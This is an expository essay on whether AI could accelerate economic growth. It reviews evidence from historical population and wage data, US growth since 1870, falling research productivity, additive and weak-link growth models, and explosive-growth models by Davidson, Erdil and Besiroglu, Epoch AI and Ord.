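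The method is a good check for hyperbolic growth, but his results do not show one continuous process. He needs three separate curves, for 10,000 to 500 BCE, 500 to 1200 CE and 1400 to 1950. Between the end of the first curve and the start of the second, his fitted growth rate falls from 0.25% a year to 0.06%, although the population had grown by more than half. He also calls the data since 1 CE exceptionally good because different estimates agree, but they would also agree if their compilers had copied or adjusted to one another. A smooth population curve is also compatible with a take-off in income, since after 1800 a growing share of the gains from technology went into higher incomes instead of more people.

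### What English records show

The evidence for England is much better than for the world as a whole, and includes wages from the thirteenth century onwards. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues combined records of farming, industry and services to estimate output from 1270. They found that income per person grew by about 0.2% a year up to 1700, enough to more than double it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, by contrast, describes almost no net growth over most of that period. Much of the increase Broadberry and colleagues found came during the Black Death, when fewer people shared the same land, so that part does not show that technology was improving.

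Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to separate the effects of population and productivity on wages. Changes in population can move wages on their own, so productivity has risen only if wages are higher than they were at the same population. By that test, English workers were no more productive in 1600 than in 1300. From 1600 on, wages were higher than the growing population would have allowed under the old technology.

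They estimate that productivity did not grow from 1250 to 1600, then grew 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The later rates are uncertain and changed between drafts. The 2021 draft, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), had 4% per decade between 1600 and 1810, and Bouscasse and colleagues' 2023 draft had 3% up to 1760 and 6% afterwards. The finding of no growth before 1600 did not change.

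That finding favours a distinct beginning but doesn't settle the question. Kremer's fit implies that world population grew by roughly 0.2% a year in those centuries, which would have required technology to improve at only about a third of that rate. Over 350 years the gain would be about a quarter, which is easy to miss in wages that doubled after the plague and then fell back. Productivity also began to rise more than a century and a half before Watt's patent, which is hard to reconcile with dating the revolution to the age of steam. Its growth then sped up, so the English record looks like a start followed by an acceleration.

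### What each reading implies for forecasts

If a single mechanism sped up growth for ten thousand years, the demographic transition only interrupted it, and growth should accelerate again once something takes over the role a growing workforce used to play. Forecasters should then treat acceleration as the default and focus on judging whether and when AI can fill that role.

If there were separate revolutions, each may have needed its own conditions, and restoring one input might not be enough to start another. Another revolution is possible, but we can't reliably predict from the historical record when it would come. Garfinkel thinks that even someone convinced of this reading should put the chance of at least one more jump in growth above 50%, but his estimate has no deadline, so it could be right even if no jump comes for a thousand years.

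Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that he still thinks the past is a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit with continuous acceleration. If better data ruled that out, he would turn to Hanson's extrapolation, which also points to explosive growth within about a century. That is a weak replacement, because two transitions can establish little. His other points are stronger. The economic theories in which AI speeds up growth do not depend on ancient population figures, although they would lose some supporting evidence. And on either reading the growth rate has changed greatly before, so forecasters of faster growth need not treat the steady 2% a year of recent generations as a law.

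The separate-revolutions reading also changes where to look for warning signs. An English observer in 1600 with perfect productivity figures for the previous 350 years would have found no sign of the coming acceleration in them. Hanson suggests looking for a small part of the economy that is already growing at the new rate. Suppose a sector makes up 0.1% of output and doubles every year. At first it adds a tenth of a percentage point to growth, too little to notice, but after seven years it is more than a tenth of the economy and adds over ten points. Most sectors that grow this fast never become that large because, as Hanson notes, they almost always slow down when the size of the rest of the economy limits them.

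## Why growth in the United States has stayed near two per cent since 1870

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) accepts this record but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will accelerate growth. The table uses Angus Maddison's estimates up to 2000 and official figures after that.

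| Period | Growth in income per person, per year | Technologies then spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1900 | 1.7% | Railways, cheap steel |
| 1900–1929 | 1.8% | Electricity, cars, telephones |
| 1929–1950 | 1.6% | Radio, refrigerators |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5% | Television, motorways, jet travel |
| 1973–2000 | 2.0% | Personal computers |
| 2000–2024 | 1.3% | The internet, smartphones |

Income rose about 16-fold over the whole period, or 1.8% a year, which is usually rounded up to 2%. The rate has also varied. Income fell by nearly a third between 1929 and 1933, but by 1942 it was back above its old trend line.

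The steadiness of US growth since 1870 is the hardest single fact to explain for anyone who expects a new technology to change the growth rate. The data are far better than the ancient figures behind the hyperbolic curves, and a lasting change would be easy to see. If electricity had permanently raised growth from 2% to 3% in 1920, Americans would now be nearly three times as rich as they are. Electricity, the car and the computer each changed how most people worked, but after each one growth stayed within about a percentage point of its earlier rate.

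Growth might have faded without these technologies, so the steady rate doesn't show that they did little. Other things that raise income were also increasing. Americans born in the 1870s spent about seven years at school, and those born around 1950 spent about 13. Women moved into paid work, and firms and governments hired many more researchers. Growth stayed level while this effort rose steeply, so the steady rate may be the result of rising effort offsetting rising difficulty, rather than a fixed limit on growth.

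### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how steep the hill has become. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. To count researchers consistently, Bloom and colleagues divide spending on research by the pay of highly educated workers. A firm that spends $10 million when such workers earn $100,000 counts as having 100 researchers, whether the money went on salaries or laboratory equipment.

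Computer chips are a well-known case of falling research productivity, the amount each researcher contributes to the growth rate. Under Moore's law, chip density doubled about every two years for decades, but sustaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in research productivity at about 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years.

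Evidence from chips alone would prove little about the economy, since researchers might have moved on to easier problems elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at crops, medicine and individual firms, and found that research productivity had declined there too. They estimate that in the United States as a whole, the number of researchers rose 23-fold after the 1930s while productivity growth fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell about 41-fold, halving every 13 years. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) draws the same inference from the national figures, since the number of researchers multiplies while productivity growth fluctuates only slightly. A review on the blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, who applied the method outside the United States and found a similar decline.

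The exact numbers depend on who counts as a researcher. Formal research budgets cover only part of invention, and there are few records of them from before the Second World War. If mechanics and shop owners did much of the inventing in the 1930s, the number of researchers rose less than 23-fold and their productivity fell less than 41-fold. Counting them probably wouldn't eliminate the decline, though, because nearly all research in the chip industry took place in firms with research budgets.

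If growth depends on research effort, then the steady 2% rate reflects how fast that effort happened to grow, and a sudden abundance of artificial researchers could raise it. But a 23-fold increase in research effort did not speed up growth, so AI would have to expand research much faster than people did in the twentieth century. Without AI, the outlook for growth is worse than the record suggests, because a country can't keep doubling its research workforce every 13 years once its population stops growing.

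### Growth by constant amounts

Thomas Philippon of New York University thinks economists have misread the shape of the series. They assume that total factor productivity, *A*, grows by a constant percentage *g*, so that after τ years

*A*(*t* + τ) = *A*(*t*) e^(*g*τ)

Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it grows by a constant amount *b* instead:

*A*(*t* + τ) = *A*(*t*) + *b*τ

Since 1947, American productivity has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. That gain was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and 1% after 60 years. In Philippon's account, the slowdown that economists have spent decades trying to explain needs no explanation, because the yearly gain did not shrink.

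He tested both formulas by estimating each from past data and forecasting 10 and 20 years ahead. On American data since 1947, the additive forecasts had smaller errors at both distances. To see whether luck could explain this, he simulated 5,000 economies in which growth really was exponential. The additive forecasts were better by as large a margin in about 2% of them, and in 4% of those where growth happened to slow down. The additive formula also forecast better in all 23 countries he examined.

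The additive and exponential formulas give similar results for a decade and then diverge. Philippon forecasts American output in 2060 with population held constant. He raises the productivity gain to the power 1.5, because better technology makes more machines worth buying and this investment increases output further. If productivity starts at 3 in 2020 and rises by 0.027 a year, it reaches 4.08 in 2060. That is a 1.36-fold gain, which raises output 1.59-fold. If productivity instead grows by a constant 1.2% a year, output doubles over the same period. Between 2020 and 2120, output rises 2.6-fold with additive growth and sixfold with exponential growth. Productivity keeps rising under additive growth, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

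His most persuasive argument concerns electricity. American productivity growth rose sharply around 1930. If that rise had come 20 years earlier, output today would be twice as high under exponential growth, because every later invention would have multiplied the early gain. Under the additive formula, output would be about 15% higher, which is much easier to believe.

Additive growth still allows for sudden acceleration. Philippon goes back to 1550, using British income for the period before good productivity data, and finds that the yearly gain jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In American data alone, the gain rose about three and a half times around 1930. His combined series shows a ninefold jump, but it switches from British to American data in that year. He puts the chance of another such break at no more than 1% a year, or up to 26% over 30 years. On this reading, the 2% record is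 partly a coincidence, because the long average combines a step up in growth in the middle of the period with a decline since then.

A newer test comes from *Is Growth Additive?* by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026; Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve, not Charles Jones). It starts with a 90% weight on the exponential model, then shifts weight towards whichever model had assigned a higher probability, ten years earlier, to the productivity figure observed. Until the 1960s the data could not distinguish between the two models, but after about 1980 nearly all the weight was on the additive one. The additive model also does better in most of the 23 countries, with Ireland the notable exception. Even Taiwan's productivity rose in nearly a straight line during its "miracle" decades. China's record is ambiguous.

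Jones and colleagues claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation and that strongly exponential growth fits badly. They could not reject a curve that bends upward slightly. A critique cited by a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* goes further. It concludes that exponential curves fit longer records better in a fair comparison, and that the straight line's recent success comes mostly from how the models treat random errors. The breaks of 1830 and 1930 support the critique's first conclusion, since a series of ever steeper lines starts to resemble a curve. For forecasts of a few decades, however, the evidence favours growth a little below 2%, which matches the figures since 2000. Some of that slowdown might be the early dip of a J-curve, but the straight-line model predicted it without assuming one.

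Philippon's result would also explain part of the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, but only part. If productivity naturally rises by constant amounts, research productivity measured in percentages will fall even when each researcher achieves as much as before. But even if the yearly gain has been constant since the 1930s, producing it came to require 23 times as many researchers, so output per researcher fell 23-fold instead of 41-fold. Philippon agrees that additive growth does not necessarily solve the puzzle of falling research productivity.

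### Weak links

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti offer a different explanation of why growth has stayed steady despite great advances in machines. They argue that growth is held back by weak links, which are tasks that production can't do without and that improve slowly. Jones observes that Americans have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, for example, but somebody must still decide which matrix to invert.

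The model in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describes production as a large set of tasks. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take a firm with two equally important tasks, drafting contracts and checking them. If it does *Y*₁ of the first and *Y*₂ of the second, its output is

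*Y* = (½*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Both tasks start at 1, so output is also 1. Software then speeds up drafting while checking stays the same.

| Drafting speeds up by a factor of | 2 | 10 | 1,000 | infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output if σ = 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Output if σ = 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | infinity |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. At that value, if contracts must be both drafted and checked, the first doubling of drafting speed brings most of the gain that faster drafting can ever bring, because unchecked contracts pile up. Whenever σ is below 1, output stays finite even with an infinite amount of one task, as long as the amounts of the others are fixed.

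Economists have estimated a related number, which measures how easily machines substitute for labour, at 0.3 to 0.7. In this model those estimates are an upper limit on σ, because they also reflect firms' ability to hand more tasks to machines. The income that computers earn also suggests that σ is low. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would spend a growing share of their money on it. Computers' share of private business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously.

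The formula implies that making software, which accounts for about 2% of GDP, infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 1%. If AI did half of all human work with infinite productivity, and that half is worth a third of GDP, GDP would rise by about 19% (Jones and Tonetti have 18%, apparently from rounding).

These two figures are too low as forecasts because everything else is held fixed, so the displaced workers stay idle. If those workers moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already in them, the 19% gain would rise to almost 50%. Retraining an accountant as a nurse takes years, so the smaller number might describe the first few years and the larger one a later decade. Even the larger gain is finite and happens only once.

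### What automation contributed after 1950

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much of past growth came from machines taking over tasks. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch itself therefore saves nothing, and by one definition automation has contributed zero to growth. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people. If a machine's cost advantage grows by 3.6% a year, it does the job at half the worker's cost 20 years after the switch.

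This leads to their main equation:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline combines people getting better at their tasks with any other source of growth. In American private business since 1950, productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate the baseline at −0.1% a year and the advantage of machines at 3.6 points a year, so machines account for essentially all the growth (0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.3). The official productivity figures already exclude the effect of more schooling, which helps explain why people contributed so little. Jones and Tonetti also guess that a graduate without a computer is not much better at writing essays today than in 1950.

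They then calculate that at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost if the list of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 and machines had kept improving only on those tasks. Improving machines on a fixed list of tasks soon adds little because the weak links limit output, as in the contract firm. The table gives the same calculation for individual industries.

| Sector | List of automated tasks frozen in | Share of productivity growth lost |
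|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 20% |

To get these results, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines were doing in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for a sector and judge how far firms had automated each one at various dates. By its estimates, the automated share of private business was 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times. They also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. This is plausible, since machines can often easily do things people find hard, such as long calculations, but nobody has tested it thoroughly.

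The paper's own checks show that its results depend heavily on ChatGPT's automation rate and on σ. Halving the automation rate cuts the estimated advantage of machines from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the explanation. Changing σ to 0.1 lowers the 87% to 57%, while changing it to 0.5 raises it to 134%, which implies that productivity would have fallen without automation. The estimates have also changed between versions, a possibility noted on the title page. The abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduced in February put the advantage of machines at 5 points or more in every sector, compared with 3 or more in the March version. A seminar summary from the same month, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), gave automation's share of past growth as "around half". The evidence therefore supports a large role for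 automation much better than it supports the figure of 87%.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They follow Bloom and colleagues in assuming that ideas get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate.

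In one run of the model, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, every machine in the economy improves as fast as machines in the computer industry have, and the gap is 9.5 points.

| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
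| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with a steady trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Long run | Rises slowly towards 19% | Infinite around 2060 |

In the first column, growth accelerates so slowly that someone living through it might not notice. In the second, clearing away the weak links takes 40 years, even with every machine improving like a computer. The date of 2060 counts from a start in 2020, when growth in the simulation was already twice the actual rate. If the real economy began to behave this way today, the same model would put infinite income in the mid-2060s.

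In both columns, some work always remains for people, but it shrinks towards nothing. Jones and Tonetti also consider a version in which 3% of tasks always need people. They mention comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom as work that people may go on doing for decades. In this version, growth rises for a time and finally sinks to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people themselves improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes even if past patterns continue. In the slower simulation, these futures are indistinguishable for 75 years, so no one alive today could tell from growth figures which one they were in.

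Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, Φ. When some work always remains but keeps shrinking, Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. Growth accelerates without limit if Φ is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if it is below 1. With human improvement at 0.5%, σ at 0.3 and output growing by 3%, an automation rate of 1.7% gives a Φ of about 1, and the computer industry's 4% gives about 2. The full calculation for the first simulation gives 0.95, which is why its growth settles at 19% a year. By the approximate formula, an automation rate of 1.75% would bring Φ to 1. ChatGPT's estimates are far less precise than that, so the model can't establish whether past patterns lead to an explosion in the distant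 future. Its result for the next 50 years is more reliable, since a small change in Φ barely alters the slow start.

### Whether automation will stay slow

The slow result follows from an assumption that automation is slow, which critics dispute. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) calls much of Jones's reasoning sensible but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that machines will take over tasks sooner than he is willing to imagine. (The post gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth in 2040, not 9.6%, so this figure also seems to have changed.) Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints.

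The critics are right that much depends on the speed of automation. By ChatGPT's estimates, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, people will still do about 14% in 2040. At 4% a year, the computer industry's rate, they would do just under 10%. At 20% a year, they would do less than 1%, and hardly any weak links would be left. No sector in the study has automated at close to that rate, though nothing in the model rules it out for AI.

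The steady growth since 1870 gives no reason to expect AI to make growth much faster. That would require AI to improve quickly at nearly everything, including manual work and work that customers or courts want a person to do. Rapid progress in writing and programming would not be enough, because the remaining tasks would become the new weak links that limit growth. A forecast of 30% growth by 2040 therefore depends on the slowest tasks, and impressive results on the fastest ones are little evidence for it. Jones thinks weak links may also bring the dangers of AI forward while they delay its benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system's software.

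Jones and Tonetti cite two other estimates, which cover only the next ten years. Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in a reply, get 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks AI can affect (about 20%), the share of those in which firms will find it worth using within ten years (about 23%), the saving in labour cost (about 27%) and labour's share of total cost (about 57%). This gives 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year.

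Aghion and Bunel question Acemoglu's choice of numbers, and a result ten times as large doesn't require extreme ones. If AI can affect 60% of tasks, firms use it in half of them and it saves 40% of the labour cost, the same multiplication gives 6.8% over the decade, or about 0.7% a year. Acemoglu's figure for how many uses will pay off within ten years is probably the weakest, because it draws on a study of computer vision. Computer vision often needs costly custom systems, while a firm can try a chatbot for a few dollars a month.

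This kind of multiplication counts savings on tasks people already do and leaves out any effect of AI on research, so it can't rule out the acceleration that Jones and Tonetti simulate. Even the higher estimate is compatible with the long record, because American income per person has grown by 1.3% a year since 2000, and an extra 0.7 points would only bring growth back to about 2%.

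## Economic models in which AI makes growth accelerate

Many economic models in which AI does research as well as other work predict growth of 30% a year or more. Their central argument is that AI could have the same effect that population growth had before the demographic transition, when extra output led to more people and so to more inventors. If AI systems can do research, a rich society can again turn output into researchers by building computers.

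### The idea equation

Most of these models start from an equation for technology that Charles Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, Ȧ is how much it rises in a year, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the flow of ideas by only 1.74. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β, so growth always slows.

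The philosopher Toby Ord explains how AI can change this. In the simplest case, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes from recent work by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all the research and *A* measures how efficiently AI software uses computers. If *C* is the amount of computing power, the supply of AI researchers is

L = CA

because doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

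Ȧ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, growth accelerates when the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1, that is, when λ is larger than β. The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | Fixed number of human researchers, β = 0.5 | AI researchers, β = 0.5 | AI researchers, β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on *A* | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
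| Fifth doubling takes | 4 years | 5 months | 2.3 years |
| Tenth doubling takes | 23 years | 8 weeks | 6.5 years |
| All ten doublings take | 75 years | 4.7 years | 30 years |

In the middle column, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after 5.3 years. In the last column, AI researchers still make progress faster than it would be with a fixed human team, but the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of researchers.

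### From better software to a larger economy

By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, λ is only about 0.32 times β for the whole economy, far below the threshold. So if the stock of computers never grew, more efficient AI researchers would not be enough to keep technology accelerating. But a growing economy can also build more computers and more of everything else that can be manufactured. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* works out when the two effects together are strong enough.

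Suppose output rises by 10%, and society spends the same shares of it as before on research, machines and AI workers, so that each of these also rises by 10%. The extra research eventually raises the level of technology by about 3.2%. The gain from the extra machines and AI workers depends on how much of production they account for.

| What investment can expand | Gain from more inputs | Gain from technology | Total |
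|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only, as today | 3.5% | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| Machines and AI workers, held back by scarce land or materials | 6% | 3.2% | 9.2% |
| Machines and AI workers, with nothing scarce | 10% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Growth accelerates if the total is above 10%, because each round of investment then adds more than the one before, whereas below 10% each round adds less. The threshold is an input gain of 6.8%, or 0.68% for each 1% of extra inputs. Today's economy falls short because investment can't produce more human workers the way it produces more machines. AI that could replace workers would remove that obstacle, and growth could then accelerate even with ideas getting harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured.

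### Davidson's estimate

Davidson reached much the same conclusion in his 2021 report. He gives the example of making laptops and handing them out around the world. At first they make people more productive, but once everyone has one, extra laptops go unused. If AI could do the work of both the laptop and its user, extra machines would stay useful. When he added this assumption to standard growth models, including ones designed to explain the steady growth of the past century, most predicted explosive growth for plausible parameter values.

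He put the chance of growth above 30% a year before 2100 at more than 10%. That figure combines a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth. He thought a bottleneck probably would not keep growth below 30%, but said he had spent very little time on that question. He also accepted that economic data showed no sign of a coming acceleration, which he took as a reason to doubt one would happen within about 20 years.

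### Erdil and Besiroglu's other arguments

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could reach 30% without any new ideas, just because society builds AI workers quickly. They calculate that this happens if the equipment for one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that society invests. From the price of AI chips and an estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, they put the cost at $15,000. At that cost, investing 20% of output, an ordinary share for a rich country, would be enough.

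This calculation leaves out chips wearing out. Their cost estimate assumes that a chip runs for three years, so about a third of the AI workforce would need replacing every year. They calculate that losses of about 30% a year double the required investment to 40% of output, a share that some East Asian economies have reached but Western ones have not. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, each AI worker costs $150,000 and society would have to invest everything it produces. However, they report that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, so it would fall tenfold in just over eight. The estimate also excludes robots, and they cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot.

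Their third argument is that automation could cause a surge in output even if growth later returned to normal. If machines do all but a share *f* of tasks in unlimited amounts, and all workers move to the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of

f^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, output rises 27-fold once people do only 10% of tasks. Spread over 12 years, that is growth of 32% a year, but over 40 years it is less than 9%.

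Most of the surge in growth would come near the end of automation, when few tasks are left to people. With σ at 0.3, each halving of the share of tasks left to people multiplies output by 2.7. If machines take over one percentage point of tasks a year, the first halving takes 50 years and adds 2 percentage points to annual growth. The halving from 10% to 5% takes five years and adds 22 points. Growth could therefore be slow in the early stages of automation and very fast later, provided that machines take over the last tasks.

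The paper reviews nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive growth. It rates five as unlikely to block such growth: regulation, scarce inputs such as land, slow automation, AI that people can't trust to do what they want, and economic statistics that fail to record the growth. It rates the other four as very unlikely to do so: research that is harder than expected, a preference for goods made by people, the lack of acceleration after earlier inventions, and the laws of physics.

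Even if each obstacle is unlikely to block explosive growth, together they may be likely to. If each of the five had a 15% chance of blocking it and each of the other four a 5% chance, all independently, the chance that none did would be only 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent, because very capable AI would help people get around several of them at once, which raises the chance that all of them fail. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AI that automates nearly everything. They give similar odds without that condition in their introduction, but they argue only for the conditional version.

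### What Epoch AI's simulation adds

Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, later built these ideas into a simulation. In *GATE* (2025), investment pays for computers and for research on chips and software. More computing power lets AI take over a larger share of tasks and do more of each, and part of the resulting output funds further investment. In the model, rapid construction is expensive, and users can add an input in fixed supply, such as land.

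Potlogea and Ho discuss a model in which an imaginary planner makes every investment decision, aiming to maximise what people can consume over time. In the basic version, the planner also knows in advance how AI will develop. The planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is more than a fifth of world output and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centre project. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing far too little in AI, and now expect explosive growth in a wider range of scenarios than before.

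Another explanation is that the basic model omits good reasons for real investors to hold back. They don't know how many tasks a larger computer will automate, and competitors may capture much of the gain. GATE has optional settings for both problems. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* says that the simulated economy still reinvests over a fifth of its output when the model includes uncertainty about how much AI can automate, but it also lists calibrating the model with real-world data as work still to be done.

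Potlogea and Ho worry that adding more and more bottlenecks to GATE would just be a way of forcing it to predict less extreme growth. That is a reasonable concern, but leaving out real bottlenecks biases the model toward faster growth. GATE also omits shortages of training data and the new kinds of work that appear as old ones disappear. It leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI too, which would make growth faster. The model works best for the years before full automation. Once machines can do everything people do, the simulated planner stops training better AI, because tasks beyond human ability have no value in the model. GATE shows that explosive growth follows from a detailed and consistent set of assumptions, but it provides little evidence that those assumptions are true.

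### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) forecast technological progress rather than economic output. They think AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The United States would drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

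One argument that AI will accelerate growth compares how fast human and AI research effort are growing. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. If human effort grows by 4% a year, AI's contribution becomes more than 21 times as large each year. Once the two are equal in size, one more year at those rates makes their total more than 11 times as large.

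The growth rate assumed for AI is based on recent trends. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better methods have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after the main training add another threefold gain. Developers can't keep multiplying their spending on computers for long once it is a noticeable share of world output. It is also unclear how much useful research a given increase in computation produces.

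Even so, a shortage of researchers may not prevent a century of progress in ten years. American productivity has grown by about 1.2% a year since 1950, a rate that would multiply it by 3.3 over a century. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate in Jones's equation, achieving that gain in ten years would take about 110 times today's research effort if doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas, or about 870 times if it raises the flow by only 41%. AI research that started equal to human research and grew 21-fold a year would pass both figures within three years.

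The harder step is turning research effort into working technology. Jones's equation includes the number of researchers, who are assumed to have the laboratories, materials and time they need. Suppose research needs thinking and experiments in equal measure, and the two are as hard to substitute for each other as drafting and checking in the contract firm example. Unlimited thinking with no extra experiments would then raise research output by only 35%. If they are easier to substitute, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, 1,000 times as much thinking would raise output 32-fold. The forecast therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for research in general.

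The Manhattan Project shows how much of a technological project can be physical work. More than 90% of its budget went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, and the rest on developing and making the weapons. AI would have saved some of that money by preventing mistakes, but workers would still have had to build the plants. Similarly, if a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those years are spent on trials in patients, answering every other question instantly would make development only 1.7 times as fast.

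MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven and that mathematics and computational biology would speed up more than particle physics or drug development. AI might design more informative experiments and replace some with simulations. A century of progress in a decade is plausible in fields where researchers work mainly on computers, but in most others it would also require a huge expansion of laboratories, trials and factories.

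### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Several of these models produce hyperbolic growth, in which output becomes infinite in a finite time. Nobody expects that to happen, but the formula affects how quickly growth seems likely to rise before the model stops applying. Ord shows that economists have overstated how easily growth models reach infinite output.

Part of the reason is their choice of equation. If technology grows according to Ȧ = *A*^r, any value of *r* above 1 leads to infinity. Ord's counterexample is

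Ȧ = A log A

The growth rate, log *A*, rises with *A*, so growth is faster than exponential. But the solution is *A*(*t*) = *A*₀^(e^*t*), which is finite at every date. If *A* starts at 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, at equal intervals of time. More generally, if Ȧ = *f*(*A*), each small step d*A* takes time d*A*/*f*(*A*). Technology reaches infinity at a finite date only if the sum of these times is finite.

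More importantly, Ord points out that in the equations above, every improvement in AI immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If Ȧ = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, continuous improvement makes *A* infinite after one year. If each generation instead takes a year and adds *A*² to *A*, then *A* rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but *A* remains finite after any finite number of generations.

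A true singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink toward zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years, and *A* becomes infinite even if each generation adds only 1 to it. If the generations instead take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so *A* stays finite at every date however much each generation adds.

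Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Rewriting the software around an AI model might take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Fast software improvements would probably run out if the slower parts stayed the same. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over research and shortened each generation, then settle at a new, much faster exponential rate, and finally level off.

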